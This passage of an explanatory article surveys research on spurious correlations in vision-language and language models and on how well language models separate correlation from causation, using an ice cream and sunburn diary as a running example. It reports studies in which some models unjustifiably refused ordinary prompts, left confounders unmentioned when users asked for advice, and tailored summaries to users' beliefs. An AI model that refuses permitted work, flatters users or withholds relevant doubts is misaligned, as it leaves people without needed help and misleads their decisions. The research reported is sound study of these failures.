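The fraction is how many times as often the words appear together as they would by chance. In the diary, ice cream and sunburn occur together on 8.2% of days, compared with 0.5 × 11% = 5.5% if they were unrelated, so the fraction is about 1.5. Dividing by the frequency of each word distinguishes words that rarely appear together from words that are rare themselves.

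Qu and Xie calculated PMI for words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images from the web. They then pasted a small picture of a second object into ordinary test photos and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to identify the main object. Its accuracy was 10 points lower for the 5% of photos with the least associated pairs than for the 5% with the most associated pairs. In 200,000 computer-generated images, the difference was 14 points, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. The result for generated images could have another explanation, since unusual scenes might be harder to draw clearly, but pasting objects into existing photos largely rules that out.

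Training CLIP further on edited photos cut the gap from 10 points to 1 on new edited photos but made almost no difference on the generated images. A model can therefore pass a test that resembles its training data and still rely on the same kind of association elsewhere.

Testing a model on edited images can also help predict how it behaves on ordinary ones. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) used edits to measure how much 18 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, rely on misleading cues. Models that relied on the cues more also hallucinated more on unedited images, with a correlation of 0.75. The relationship is weaker for individual objects, so the paper limits its claim to averages over many objects.

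### Larger models

Theoretical arguments and test results are both mixed on whether larger models rely less on misleading associations. CounterAnimal provides some of the best evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images, and found that unusual backgrounds reduced accuracy by 20.0 points in the smallest model and 10.6 points in the largest. They left out the model they had used to choose the photos, which makes the comparison fairer. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing real members of a category from images that contain only a misleading cue.

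Larger models make fewer mistakes on unusual backgrounds, but it is less clear whether they rely less on the background. In the CounterAnimal comparison, the smallest model misclassified 27% of animals on usual backgrounds and 47% on unusual ones, while the largest misclassified 12% and 23%. The largest model made about half as many errors in both settings, but its error rate still nearly doubled on unusual backgrounds.

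Model size made little difference on Qu and Xie's generated images. Among four models trained on the same data, the gap between common and rare pairings was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest.

Model size may help less when several cues mislead at once. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, UrbanCars, models classify a car as an urban or a country type. Each image has an urban or country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so both cues can point to the wrong answer. The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68 on ordinary image recognition. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue and 0.05 on UrbanCars.

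These correlations could be confounded, because larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better at ordinary recognition in 25 of them. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. This nearly even split suggests that size has no reliable effect on UrbanCars performance, rather than a harmful one.

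CLIP models of the same four sizes, all trained on LAION-2B, appear in both studies:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Accuracy lost on unusual animal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 points | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 points | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 13.5 points | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 points | 78.4% |

The largest model performs best on both tests, but the second-smallest model performs better than the smallest on one test and much worse on the other.

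### More data and better data

On CounterAnimal, increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion LAION images reduced the loss of accuracy only slightly, from 20.9 to 20.0 points in one network and from 17.6 to 16.0 in a larger one. Better filtering helped more. The losses were 14.4 and 10.2 points when the two billion images came from a collection that an automatic filter had selected for quality.

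Sarridis and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the amount of training data. Its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.57 when there was one misleading cue and 0.41 on UrbanCars, where model size no longer correlated with that accuracy.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different ranges of dataset size. For models trained on unfiltered collections, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21% with 13 million images to 41% with 128 million and 62% with a billion, then was 61% with 12.8 billion. More data therefore seems to help a great deal at first and then stop helping. CounterAnimal compares 400 million with two billion images, which is mostly in the range where accuracy had levelled off.

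Filtering helped on UrbanCars too. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of two billion images averaged 79% on the worst group, against 54% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues credit filtering alone for this difference, but the comparison can't establish that because the two sets of models also differed in design.

### Everyday questions about pictures

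Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading associations in models that answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 errors that a spurious cue might explain, such as an umbrella leading the model to say a sunny day was rainy. For each error, the team generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue.

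None of the 15 models they tested scored above 37.9% on the original 124 questions, where random guessing would score 40.7%. This sounds worse than it is, because the team had chosen questions that a strong model got wrong. The generated images with the cue are a fairer test:

| Smaller and larger model | Images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 and 90 billion parameters | 42.6% and 38.1% | 73.1% and 78.2% |
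| Qwen 2.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 42.8% and 42.4% | 79.8% and 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 23.4% and 47.0% | 73.6% and 82.7% |

GPT-4o did twice as well as its smaller version, even though the questions came from its own mistakes. In the other two families, the larger model was no better at resisting the cues.

Comparing images with and without the cue is a good design, but ten of each is a small sample. A model that ignored the cue and was right half the time would show a gap of 30 points or more by luck about 13% of the time, and Yang and colleagues tested three models, which gave each question three chances to produce such a gap. Some of the 124 cues may therefore not mislead models. The main results also compare images that contain the cue with unrelated ordinary questions, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions.

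Warning GPT-4o to look out for spurious features raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Further training on images with misleading cues worked better, raising the smaller Qwen model's score from 35% to 78% on cues it had not seen in training. But the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%. The researchers suggest that models need such shortcuts to perform as well as they usually do. Another possibility is that the training taught the model to avoid the obvious answer, which is right for most pictures.

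### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have the problem. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about videos without showing them the videos. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 58% to 64% of the questions on three benchmarks. The paper attributes most of larger models' improvement on these benchmarks to better language skills, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands more of what it sees.

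In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues studied associations that language models pick up when developers train them to be useful assistants. They changed only the style of 1,500 reasoning questions, copying a format used for tasks with one-word answers in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2, had nearly the same results as before, which suggests that the new style hadn't made the questions harder.

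The same study went beyond the usual test of editing questions to see whether a model relies on a feature. It also retrained the model on changed data, which can show which examples taught it to rely on that feature. Tülu 3's training data included about 250 examples of correcting false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained it with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions and their correct answers, it rejected true claims less often.

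Murray and colleagues also used an automated search to find prompts that trigger the wrong kind of response in commercial models. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the two smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, unjustifiably refused nearly all of the final prompts from one search, while the largest, Opus, unjustifiably refused only 1%. Opus also wrongly contradicted users less often. But it wrote unnecessary code for 32% of the prompts from another search, compared with 28% for Haiku and 15% for Sonnet. The searches selected prompts that triggered these errors, so everyday rates would be much lower.

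### Confident false answers

When a model is trained on web data, researchers rarely know how strong an association was in the training text. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled this strength by inventing 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. They set the probability, ρ, that a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. They then trained language models on some of the profiles and taught them to reply "I don't know" to questions about people who weren't in the training profiles.

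As ρ increased, the models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data and refused fewer questions about people who were not in it. They filled in the missing facts from the surname. Methods for detecting false answers also worked less well, including those that measure a model's uncertainty or examine its internal activity. Increasing the model's size from 100 million to a billion parameters didn't help, but even a billion is tiny by current standards.

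The uncertainty measures fail because the misleading association usually gives the right answer. If ρ is 0.9, a guess from the surname is right at least nine times in ten for anyone whose profile follows the same pattern. High confidence is then a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't show which cases are exceptions.

The researchers also looked for the effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They asked factual questions, collected the wrong answers, and measured how often the things named in the question and in the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When those things appeared together more often, the models rated their wrong answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts. This result agrees with the controlled experiment but is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not change the associations in these models' training data,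 and pairs that often appear together may differ from other pairs in many ways.

### Replacing events with letters

One possible fix is to rewrite a model's training text so that the model can't use familiar associations. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, replace each event in a question with a random capital letter. A rule such as "if it is hot, people eat ice cream" might become "if K, then D". Another language model does the rewriting, guided by two or three examples that people prepared. Because the letters change from one question to the next, the model being trained has to learn from the logical structure.

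Gui and Ji tested a model with three billion parameters on logic puzzles that provide facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. Some puzzles agreed with common sense. In others, the researchers swapped the events to make the scenarios unlikely or novel.

| Training data | Familiar puzzles | Puzzles with swapped events |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary examples | 99.75% | 61.5% |
| 100 rewritten examples | 89% | 83.75% |
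| Full set of ordinary examples | 100% | 58% |
| Full set of rewritten examples | 99.25% | 91.5% |

Adding more ordinary examples did not improve accuracy on the swapped puzzles, but rewriting raised it by 22 points with 100 examples and by more than 33 with the full set. Rewriting also lowered accuracy on familiar questions. Gui and Ji report a drop of under 3%, which is correct for the full set, but the drop was almost 11 points with 100 examples.

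The benefit was less consistent on CLadder, a set of formal questions about cause and effect. For models that also learned to write out their reasoning, rewriting 100 examples raised accuracy on swapped events from 69% to 78%. With the full training set, accuracy was 96% without rewriting and 95% with it.

Users must also have every new question rewritten before the model sees it, and the rewriting can go wrong. More fundamentally, the method works only if the question contains all the information needed to answer it. The mayor's question about the two-column diary does not, and replacing "ice cream" and "sunburn" with K and D would prevent a model from using what it knows about ice cream and skin.

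## Testing whether a language model tells correlation from causation

A language model that says ice cream doesn't cause sunburn may only be repeating a textbook. At least three abilities could produce that answer, and each needs its own test.

| Ability | A test based on the diary | What the correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling known causes | Does ice cream cause sunburn? | Having learned the fact from text |
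| Deriving causes from stated correlations | A, B and C all correlate, but A and B are independent once C is held fixed. Does it follow that A causes B? | Applying formal rules, since the letters carry no meaning |
| Analysing data | Here are 1,000 days of records. What would a ban do? | Deciding what to hold fixed, then calculating correctly |

A model might recall thousands of medical facts and still misread a table, or apply the formal rules perfectly but be unable to recall anything about skin. It might also have all three abilities and not use them when a user asks for something else, such as a speech in favour of the ban.

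### Recalling causes or working them out

Researchers disagree about how much the first ability is worth. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a range of causal tasks. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 did better than all existing methods. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that language models could identify causal relationships from variable names alone, and that they beat statistical methods that used data.

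A language model's background knowledge could be valuable here, because the diary alone can't rule out that eating ice cream heats the town. A model that has read about weather and ice cream can rule this out, and it makes no difference to the mayor whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or remembered it. So it's not surprising that a model given the variable names beats methods that use only the data.

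Zečević and colleagues (2023) call language models "causal parrots". They argue that models do well on these tests only because the training text stated the causal relationships explicitly, and the models retrieve them when asked. If so, a high score mostly reflects how thoroughly people have written about a subject, and a model would be most reliable on well-documented subjects, where an analyst least needs help.

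Both accounts can explain a correct answer about ice cream. They differ on how a model would handle a relationship that its training text never stated, so familiar examples can't show which account is right.

Joshi and colleagues therefore invented 100 events with names such as "event5" and connected them in a causal graph. For each of several kinds of relation, they generated 40,000 short scenarios. Some described the order of events, others described which events happened in the same place, and others described what would have happened if an event had not occurred. They trained LLaMA2, a 2023 model from Meta, on these scenarios and compared the probabilities it gave to statements about which event caused which.

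The seven-billion-parameter version learned word order first. When the training sentences always named the earlier event first, the model identified 93% of the true causal relationships if the test sentences also named the cause first, but only 2% if they used the form "event9 is caused by event5". A model trained this way on "ice cream came before sunburn" would prefer both "ice cream causes sunburn" and "ice cream is caused by sunburn", because ice cream comes first in each.

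Reversing the order of the names in a tenth of the data was enough to reduce this habit. The model then fell into the *post hoc* fallacy, treating earlier events as causes of later ones. It did learn some valid rules, such as that a later event can't cause an earlier one. But it had trouble with statements such as "if it had not rained, the sidewalk would not have been wet", which point to a cause more directly than anything else in the data. Versions of LLaMA2 with up to 70 billion parameters did no better on these.

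This is good but limited evidence for the parrot account. Joshi and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and they scored the probabilities of short sentences instead of letting the model write out its reasoning. The experiment shows what LLaMA2 learned from such text in 2024. The result may not apply to a newer model that can reread the text and reason about it step by step.

A model that relies on recalled knowledge may give little warning when it is wrong. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested small open models on judging whether one variable directly causes another. It scored their confidence on a measure where 50% means the confidence carries no information. When Google's Gemma 4 E4B was given only the variables' names, the confidence it stated in words scored between 32% and 54% on four datasets. Probabilities calculated from its output scored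 between 50% and 69%, and these scores rose to between 61% and 87% when the model was given more information about the variables. An analyst relying on such a model would do better to use the calculated probabilities than to ask it how sure it is.

### Deriving causes from stated correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark that calls its variables A, B, C and so on, so that a model can't answer by recalling facts about them. Each question lists the statistical relations among two to six variables, states that no other variables are involved, and asks whether a causal claim follows. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the listed relations.

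Suppose A is ice cream, B is sunburn and C is the weather. Three causal graphs fit the diary, and A directly causes B in none of them, so it doesn't follow that A directly causes B. It also doesn't follow that A and B have a common cause, because that holds in only one of the three graphs. A model that has memorised the ice cream example could easily get this wrong, since the weather does in fact cause both.

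The resident's social media posts allow a firmer conclusion. On hot days, ice cream and sunburn are independent of each other, but both correlate with posting. If no other variables are involved, the only graph that fits is one in which ice cream and sunburn both cause posting, so "ice cream directly causes posting" follows from the correlations alone.

Jin and colleagues generated 207,972 questions of this kind and tested 17 models on 1,162 of them. They scored the models by F1 instead of accuracy because most of the claims don't follow. F1 combines precision (the share of claims the model accepts that are valid) with recall (the share of valid claims that the model accepts).

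| Answers from | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BART MNLI, the best of the 17 models | 33.4 | 78.5% |
| GPT-4, as of April 2023 | 29.1 | 64.6% |
| GPT-3 Curie, which accepted every claim | 26.4 | 15.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.4 | 62.8% |
| Rejecting every claim | 0 | 84.8% |

Jin and colleagues describe the results as close to random. GPT-4 scored less than three points higher than GPT-3 Curie, which accepted every claim. About one in five of the claims GPT-4 accepted were valid.

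Models trained on the benchmark did well on its original questions but much worse when the wording or variable names changed. The best trained model, a version of RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B, C became Z, Y, X. Another model, GPT2-Large, fell from 94.3 to 32.0 with the new names. The names make no difference to the logic, so these models had learned spurious correlations from the benchmark.

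Some of the original failure came from not applying a known method, the PC algorithm, on which Corr2Cause is based. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between any pair that is independent, either outright or when other variables are held fixed. Next it looks for colliders, which determine the direction of some arrows, and then infers any other directions that follow. For the posts, it would remove the link between ice cream and sunburn and then identify posting as their common effect.

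Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, asked models one question for each step of this algorithm and included the earlier answers in each new prompt. Five models did better this way than with ordinary prompts, and the results remained consistent when the researchers renamed variables or reworded the questions. The improvement shows that the low scores of 2023 were not a fixed limit, and those scores don't indicate how current models would do. But the method works partly because a person supplied the procedure, so the study doesn't show that the models would have chosen it themselves.

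### Questions with several right answers

Developers often have a model answer a question several times and then take the most frequent answer, but this can select a wrong answer when a causal question has several correct ones. Suppose sunshine warms the air and burns people, and heat makes them buy ice cream. A model is asked what to hold fixed when measuring the effect of ice cream on sunburn. It could correctly answer temperature, sunshine, or both. If it gives each of these answers 20% of the time and wrongly says "nothing" 40% of the time, "nothing" is likely to be the most frequent answer even though 60% of the answers are correct, and collecting more answers makes this more likely.

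In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) collected sets of eight answers from small open models. In 39% of the 576 sets that contained at least one valid answer, the most frequent answer was invalid.

The program CALVER checks eight language-model answers to each question against the rules for causal graphs, including the back-door rule. It returns the answer that passes the most checks, or the first of these if several tie. On 126 questions with several valid answers, it chose a valid one 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting and for other methods, including one that used a second language model as a judge. These figures don't measure the ability of the leading models of August 2026, because the answers came from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and CALVER can't succeed when all eight answers are wrong.

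On these questions, CALVER also had the correct graph and used the same rules as the final grading, so it was bound to have an advantage over voting. Vaidya and colleagues also found gains in other tests where the model had to build the graph from a text description, but they note that a single missing confounder can reverse the verdict even if the rest of the graph is nearly perfect. A checker like this can confirm that holding temperature fixed is right for a given graph, but it can't detect whether sunshine was wrongly left out of that graph.

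### Giving a model the data

Du and colleagues built the CausalPitfalls benchmark to test whether models can avoid well-known errors when analysing data. It has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets, and covers problems such as confounding, selection by a collider and variables on the causal path. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered in two ways: directly from the raw data, or by writing code, running it and interpreting the results.

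| Model | Overall score, direct | Overall score, with code | Confounding and selection, direct | Confounding and selection, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% | 41.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% | 17.3% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 32.4% | 36.1% | 25.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 29.4% | 18.7% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4% | 7.7% | 17.3% | 4.7% |

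Writing code helped most of the stronger models, especially with the errors closest to the ice cream example. It hurt some weaker ones, whose code often failed to run. The grading gave partial credit for steps such as identifying the confounder and comparing subgroups, so a score of 43% doesn't mean that 57% of the conclusions were wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its scores differed from human graders' scores by an average of 11% of the maximum.

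The questions came in five versions with progressively fewer hints. The easiest named the confounder and included an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest contained only the question of whether the treatment affected the outcome. From the easiest version to the hardest, o4-mini's score fell from 61% to 18% without code and from 57% to 33% with code. These models were much better at adjusting for a confounder than at identifying the need to, which is a serious weakness if the user has never heard of confounding.

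### When names override the data

Du and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which knowledge about names works against the analysis. They simulated datasets about a drink and people's health, making the drink beneficial in some and harmful in others. Then they called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and asked three models about its effect.

| Name of the drink | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
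|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini answered according to the name every time. Claude's answers did not depend on the name, but they were the same every time, so there is no sign it used the data either. Each model was right in two of the four cases, no better than guessing. Four cases are too few to estimate how often models behave this way, but the design is good because it separates the influence of the name from that of the data.

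The result also complicates the case for relying on recalled knowledge. Kıcıman and colleagues were impressed that language models could judge a relationship from the names of the variables, but this approach fails when a particular drink isn't what its name suggests.

The same design would work for the ice cream example. An examiner could give a model the diary's two sunburn rates and ask how a ban on ice cream would affect sunburn. One version of the question would say that the resident chose when to eat ice cream, and the other that a coin toss decided. A model that only recites the textbook answer would say both times that the ban would have no effect, even though the coin toss rules out the weather as an explanation for the difference between the rates.

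Models can also repeat warnings about confounding that don't fit the data. Du and colleagues gave models real data on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed bias in favour of men. All the tested models got this wrong. Some attributed the difference in success rates to gender, while others invoked Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses or disappears within subgroups because of a confounder. Neither explanation is right, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields, and no field showed a clear difference once the analysis allowed for the number of comparisons.

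### Seeing an effect where there is none

Psychologists study a related error in people by showing them a series of patients, some of whom took a drug and some of whom recovered, and asking how well the drug works. In the versions that test for the error, patients recover equally often with and without the drug. The diary's hot days have the same pattern.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted this test for language models. They generated 1,000 such cases, each listing between 20 and 100 patients, and asked each model for a rating from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini rated about a fifth of the cases zero, Claude fewer than one in twenty, and GPT-4o mini none.

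Carro and colleagues treat any rating above zero as an illusion, which is too strict. If 50 patients took the drug and 50 didn't, and 40% of each group recovered, the true difference could still be almost 20 percentage points in either direction. Some high ratings might also reflect sound medical knowledge, because some cases used established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever. But this can't be the main explanation, because the models rated invented drugs at least as highly.

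The scale may have contributed to the errors. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers, and the only correct answer in this test was an extreme. They also had no human results for comparison, and the models date from 2024. An average of 76 for drugs that made no difference is still hard to defend, but this test can't show how large the bias is or whether people would do better.

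### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

By 2026, models could carry out an entire statistical analysis, which made a different type of error possible, where the code runs and the method sounds reasonable but the result is wrong. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, September 2026) tests for this error.

The test covers methods that economists use when they can't randomise. One of these, difference-in-differences, might compare the change in sunburn after a town bans ice cream with the change over the same period in a town without a ban. Each model received a research question and a description and preview of the data, then wrote code to estimate the effect. An estimate passed if it was within 50% of the result from a reference analysis of the same data.

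The seven models in the main comparison passed between 10 and 88 of the 100 scenarios. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error, 66 (15.5%) failed because the estimate was too far off or the output contained no usable estimate. With a stricter tolerance of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

Failure rates varied widely between models. Kimi accounts for 35 of the 66 failures, and without it the overall failure rate falls to about 8%. When their code ran, Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus passed 98% and 94% of the time. A limit on response length also affected the number of scenarios passed, because it cut off many of Gemini's responses. So the near-failing marks that Du and colleagues gave earlier models don't apply to the best models of 2026, at least when the user has already specified the question and the data.

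Choosing the right analysis was harder. In a second experiment, nine models read about the setting of a real economics paper and committed to a design before seeing any data. They then applied it to a simulated dataset with the same structure. Their analyses matched the reference on both the estimate and its margin of error in 15.0% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the reference design, 51.5% matched.

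Some of that improvement may have little to do with causal understanding. The reference design included instructions on details such as units and how to calculate the margin of error, where a model could make a defensible choice that differed from the reference. On the two newest pairs of papers and datasets, only models from the family that had helped to build the references improved. Nearly half of the analyses still missed the target with the design supplied, so a user shouldn't assume an analysis is right because its design is.

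A model's explanation doesn't reliably show whether its number is correct. Zhang and colleagues used simple keyword rules to classify each response as describing a positive or negative effect. The description matched the true direction in 68% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones.

### Advice for someone who wants to act

A model that can recognise weak evidence may not mention the weakness when the user has asked for something else. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with four of the most capable models then available. Six scenarios described a correlation between a company's use of AI and a good result, such as faster report writing. In each, something else could explain the result, such as workflow changes made at the same time.

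In one version of each prompt, the user asked the model to examine the data academically, "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the other, the user asked for management advice to present at a meeting. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, but not if it only made a general remark about being careful.

| Model | Cautious when examining the data | Cautious when giving advice | Cautious after a request to reconsider |
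|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the models gave new advice and were then told, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." This prompt mentioned no confounder or other specific problem, so the models must have been able to find the problems themselves. This suggests that their failure to warn the user didn't come from a lack of ability.

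Okumura argues that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution when a user wants to act. The experiment can't establish this, because the two prompts differ in more than their setting. The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both explicitly ask about causal relationships, but the advice prompt doesn't. The models may just have answered the question they were asked. A fairer comparison would include an academic prompt that doesn't mention causes and a business prompt that does.

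In one of the six scenarios, the advice prompt asked how the company should judge the evidence, without mentioning causes, and 34 of the 40 responses were cautious. The advice prompts in the other five asked for a proposal, a plan or an explanation to persuade others, and only one of the 200 responses was cautious. This fits Okumura's explanation, since a request for help with a decision already taken leaves less room for doubt. But the scenarios also differed in subject, and Okumura noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

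Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its grades and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for Opus 4.7's own advice. Grading errors of this size are too small to explain the differences in the table, but they could change the exact percentages.

The wording of the mayor's request could therefore determine whether the model mentions the weather. Asked to help explain the ice cream ban to the council, the model might write a persuasive speech, but if the mayor asks what else could explain the figures, it might point out that hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn, which would remove the reason for the ban.

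Similar problems arise when models explain data from phones and watches to their users. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) found that explanations went beyond the data mainly by making unsupported causal claims and expressing too much confidence. Prompts that limited what the model could infer reduced these causal claims fairly consistently, but reduced overconfidence less reliably. The size of the problem varied considerably between models.

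### Summaries of research

Many people will encounter the difference between correlation and causation when they read an AI summary of a study. In August 2026, Isch, Dörr and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of how researchers and language models describe study findings. They analysed 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which record many people or places at a single point in time and provide very little basis for causal claims.

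According to the news site Silicon Canals, 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The rate was close to 20% from 1980 to 2000 and had passed 60% by 2024. *Narrative License*, a page from the University of Pennsylvania research group, attributes most such overstatement to the appeal of a clear story and to academic incentives, not to deliberate deception.

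The 46% applies only to this type of article, because the researchers excluded studies with designs better suited to finding causes. The trained classifier that did the labelling probably missed some causal language. But when the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals by hand, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional, so some of the causal language in that sample may have been justified.

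The researchers then gave each of 1,105 American graduates one of several versions of such an abstract, and asked most of them to summarise what the study showed. GPT-4.1 summarised the same versions.

| Version of the abstract | People's summaries with causal claims | GPT-4.1's summaries with causal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, with a note that the study can't establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
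| The same, with feedback on the wording as well | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten without causal wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

Rewriting the abstract to remove causal claims helped people most, but GPT-4.1 still put such claims into nine out of ten summaries of the rewritten text. An explicit warning had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1 than on people, for whom the warning alone made no statistically significant difference. Careful writing by researchers would therefore not have been enough to keep GPT-4.1 from overstating their results.

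A follow-up tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with four prompts. When the prompt asked for plain language or for the real-world significance of the findings, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the original abstracts did. When it asked for caution, the average rate of such claims fell to 5.0%, although GPT-4.1 did no better than the abstracts. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* presents the models as both a risk and a possible remedy.

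Ordinary readers are likely to write prompts like these, because someone who finds an abstract difficult will want plain language and will probably not think to ask for caution about causes. The researchers add that models can also change their summaries to suit a user's attitudes and beliefs, so a supporter and an opponent of the ice cream ban could receive different accounts of the same study.

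## Turning human knowledge into limits on the search

Du and colleagues' models did much better at analysing data when the question named the confounder. Naming it is one kind of hint, a piece of human knowledge that rules out some candidate relationships before or during learning. Researchers propose some hints to save time, because they leave fewer possibilities to check, and others to answer questions that observation can't settle, such as whether eating ice cream heats the town.

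A faster computer can make up for missing human knowledge that would only have saved time, but only an experiment can replace knowledge of something the records don't determine.

### What a hint removes

Of the 25 causal graphs for temperature, ice cream and sunburn, 12 remain if we assume that neither ice cream nor sunburn affects temperature. Temperature may or may not affect ice cream, and it may or may not affect sunburn, which makes four combinations. In each, the arrow between ice cream and sunburn may point either way or be absent, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 graphs. If we also assume that sunburn doesn't make people buy ice cream, 4 × 2 = 8 remain.

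But the number of graphs left doesn't reliably show how useful a hint is. The diary has already narrowed the 25 graphs to three: the true one and two chains with temperature in the middle. In all three, ice cream and sunburn correlate overall but are independent on days with the same temperature, so more days of records would not show which graph is true.

| Assumption | Graphs left | Graphs left that fit the diary |
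|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 3 |
| Nothing affects temperature | 12 | 1 |
| Sunburn doesn't directly affect ice cream | 17 | 3 |
| Both | 8 | 1 |

The assumption about temperature leaves only the true graph. The assumption about sunburn removes eight graphs, but the diary had already ruled them all out.

Neither assumption is about the effect of ice cream on sunburn. But the assumption about temperature, combined with the diary, implies that banning ice cream would not affect sunburn. A person can therefore supply an obvious fact and learn a less obvious one, provided that the data include every common cause and no effects exactly cancel each other out.

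For ten variables, the most complete knowledge of timing and direction possible is a full causal order, a list in which each variable can affect only the ones after it. Each of the 45 pairs then has either an arrow in the permitted direction or no arrow.

| What people know about ten variables | Graphs left | Time to check them at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 130 years |
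| Which five come before the other five | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | about 11 months |
| The full order | 2⁴⁵, or 3.5 × 10¹³ | about 10 hours |

The order removes all but about one graph in 120,000 and still leaves 35 trillion.

Once people have supplied the order of the variables, the direction of any arrow between two of them is known. An analyst can then test whether each arrow exists instead of listing every possible graph. The test is whether the two variables are still associated when every other variable that comes before the later one is held fixed. Ten variables require 45 tests, which identify a single graph if there is enough data and there are no hidden common causes.

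### Why some causal knowledge has to come from outside

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the general principle in 1989 as "no causes in, no causes out". Judea Pearl's version, quoted in a Center for Global Development blog post, is that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational studies can't test.

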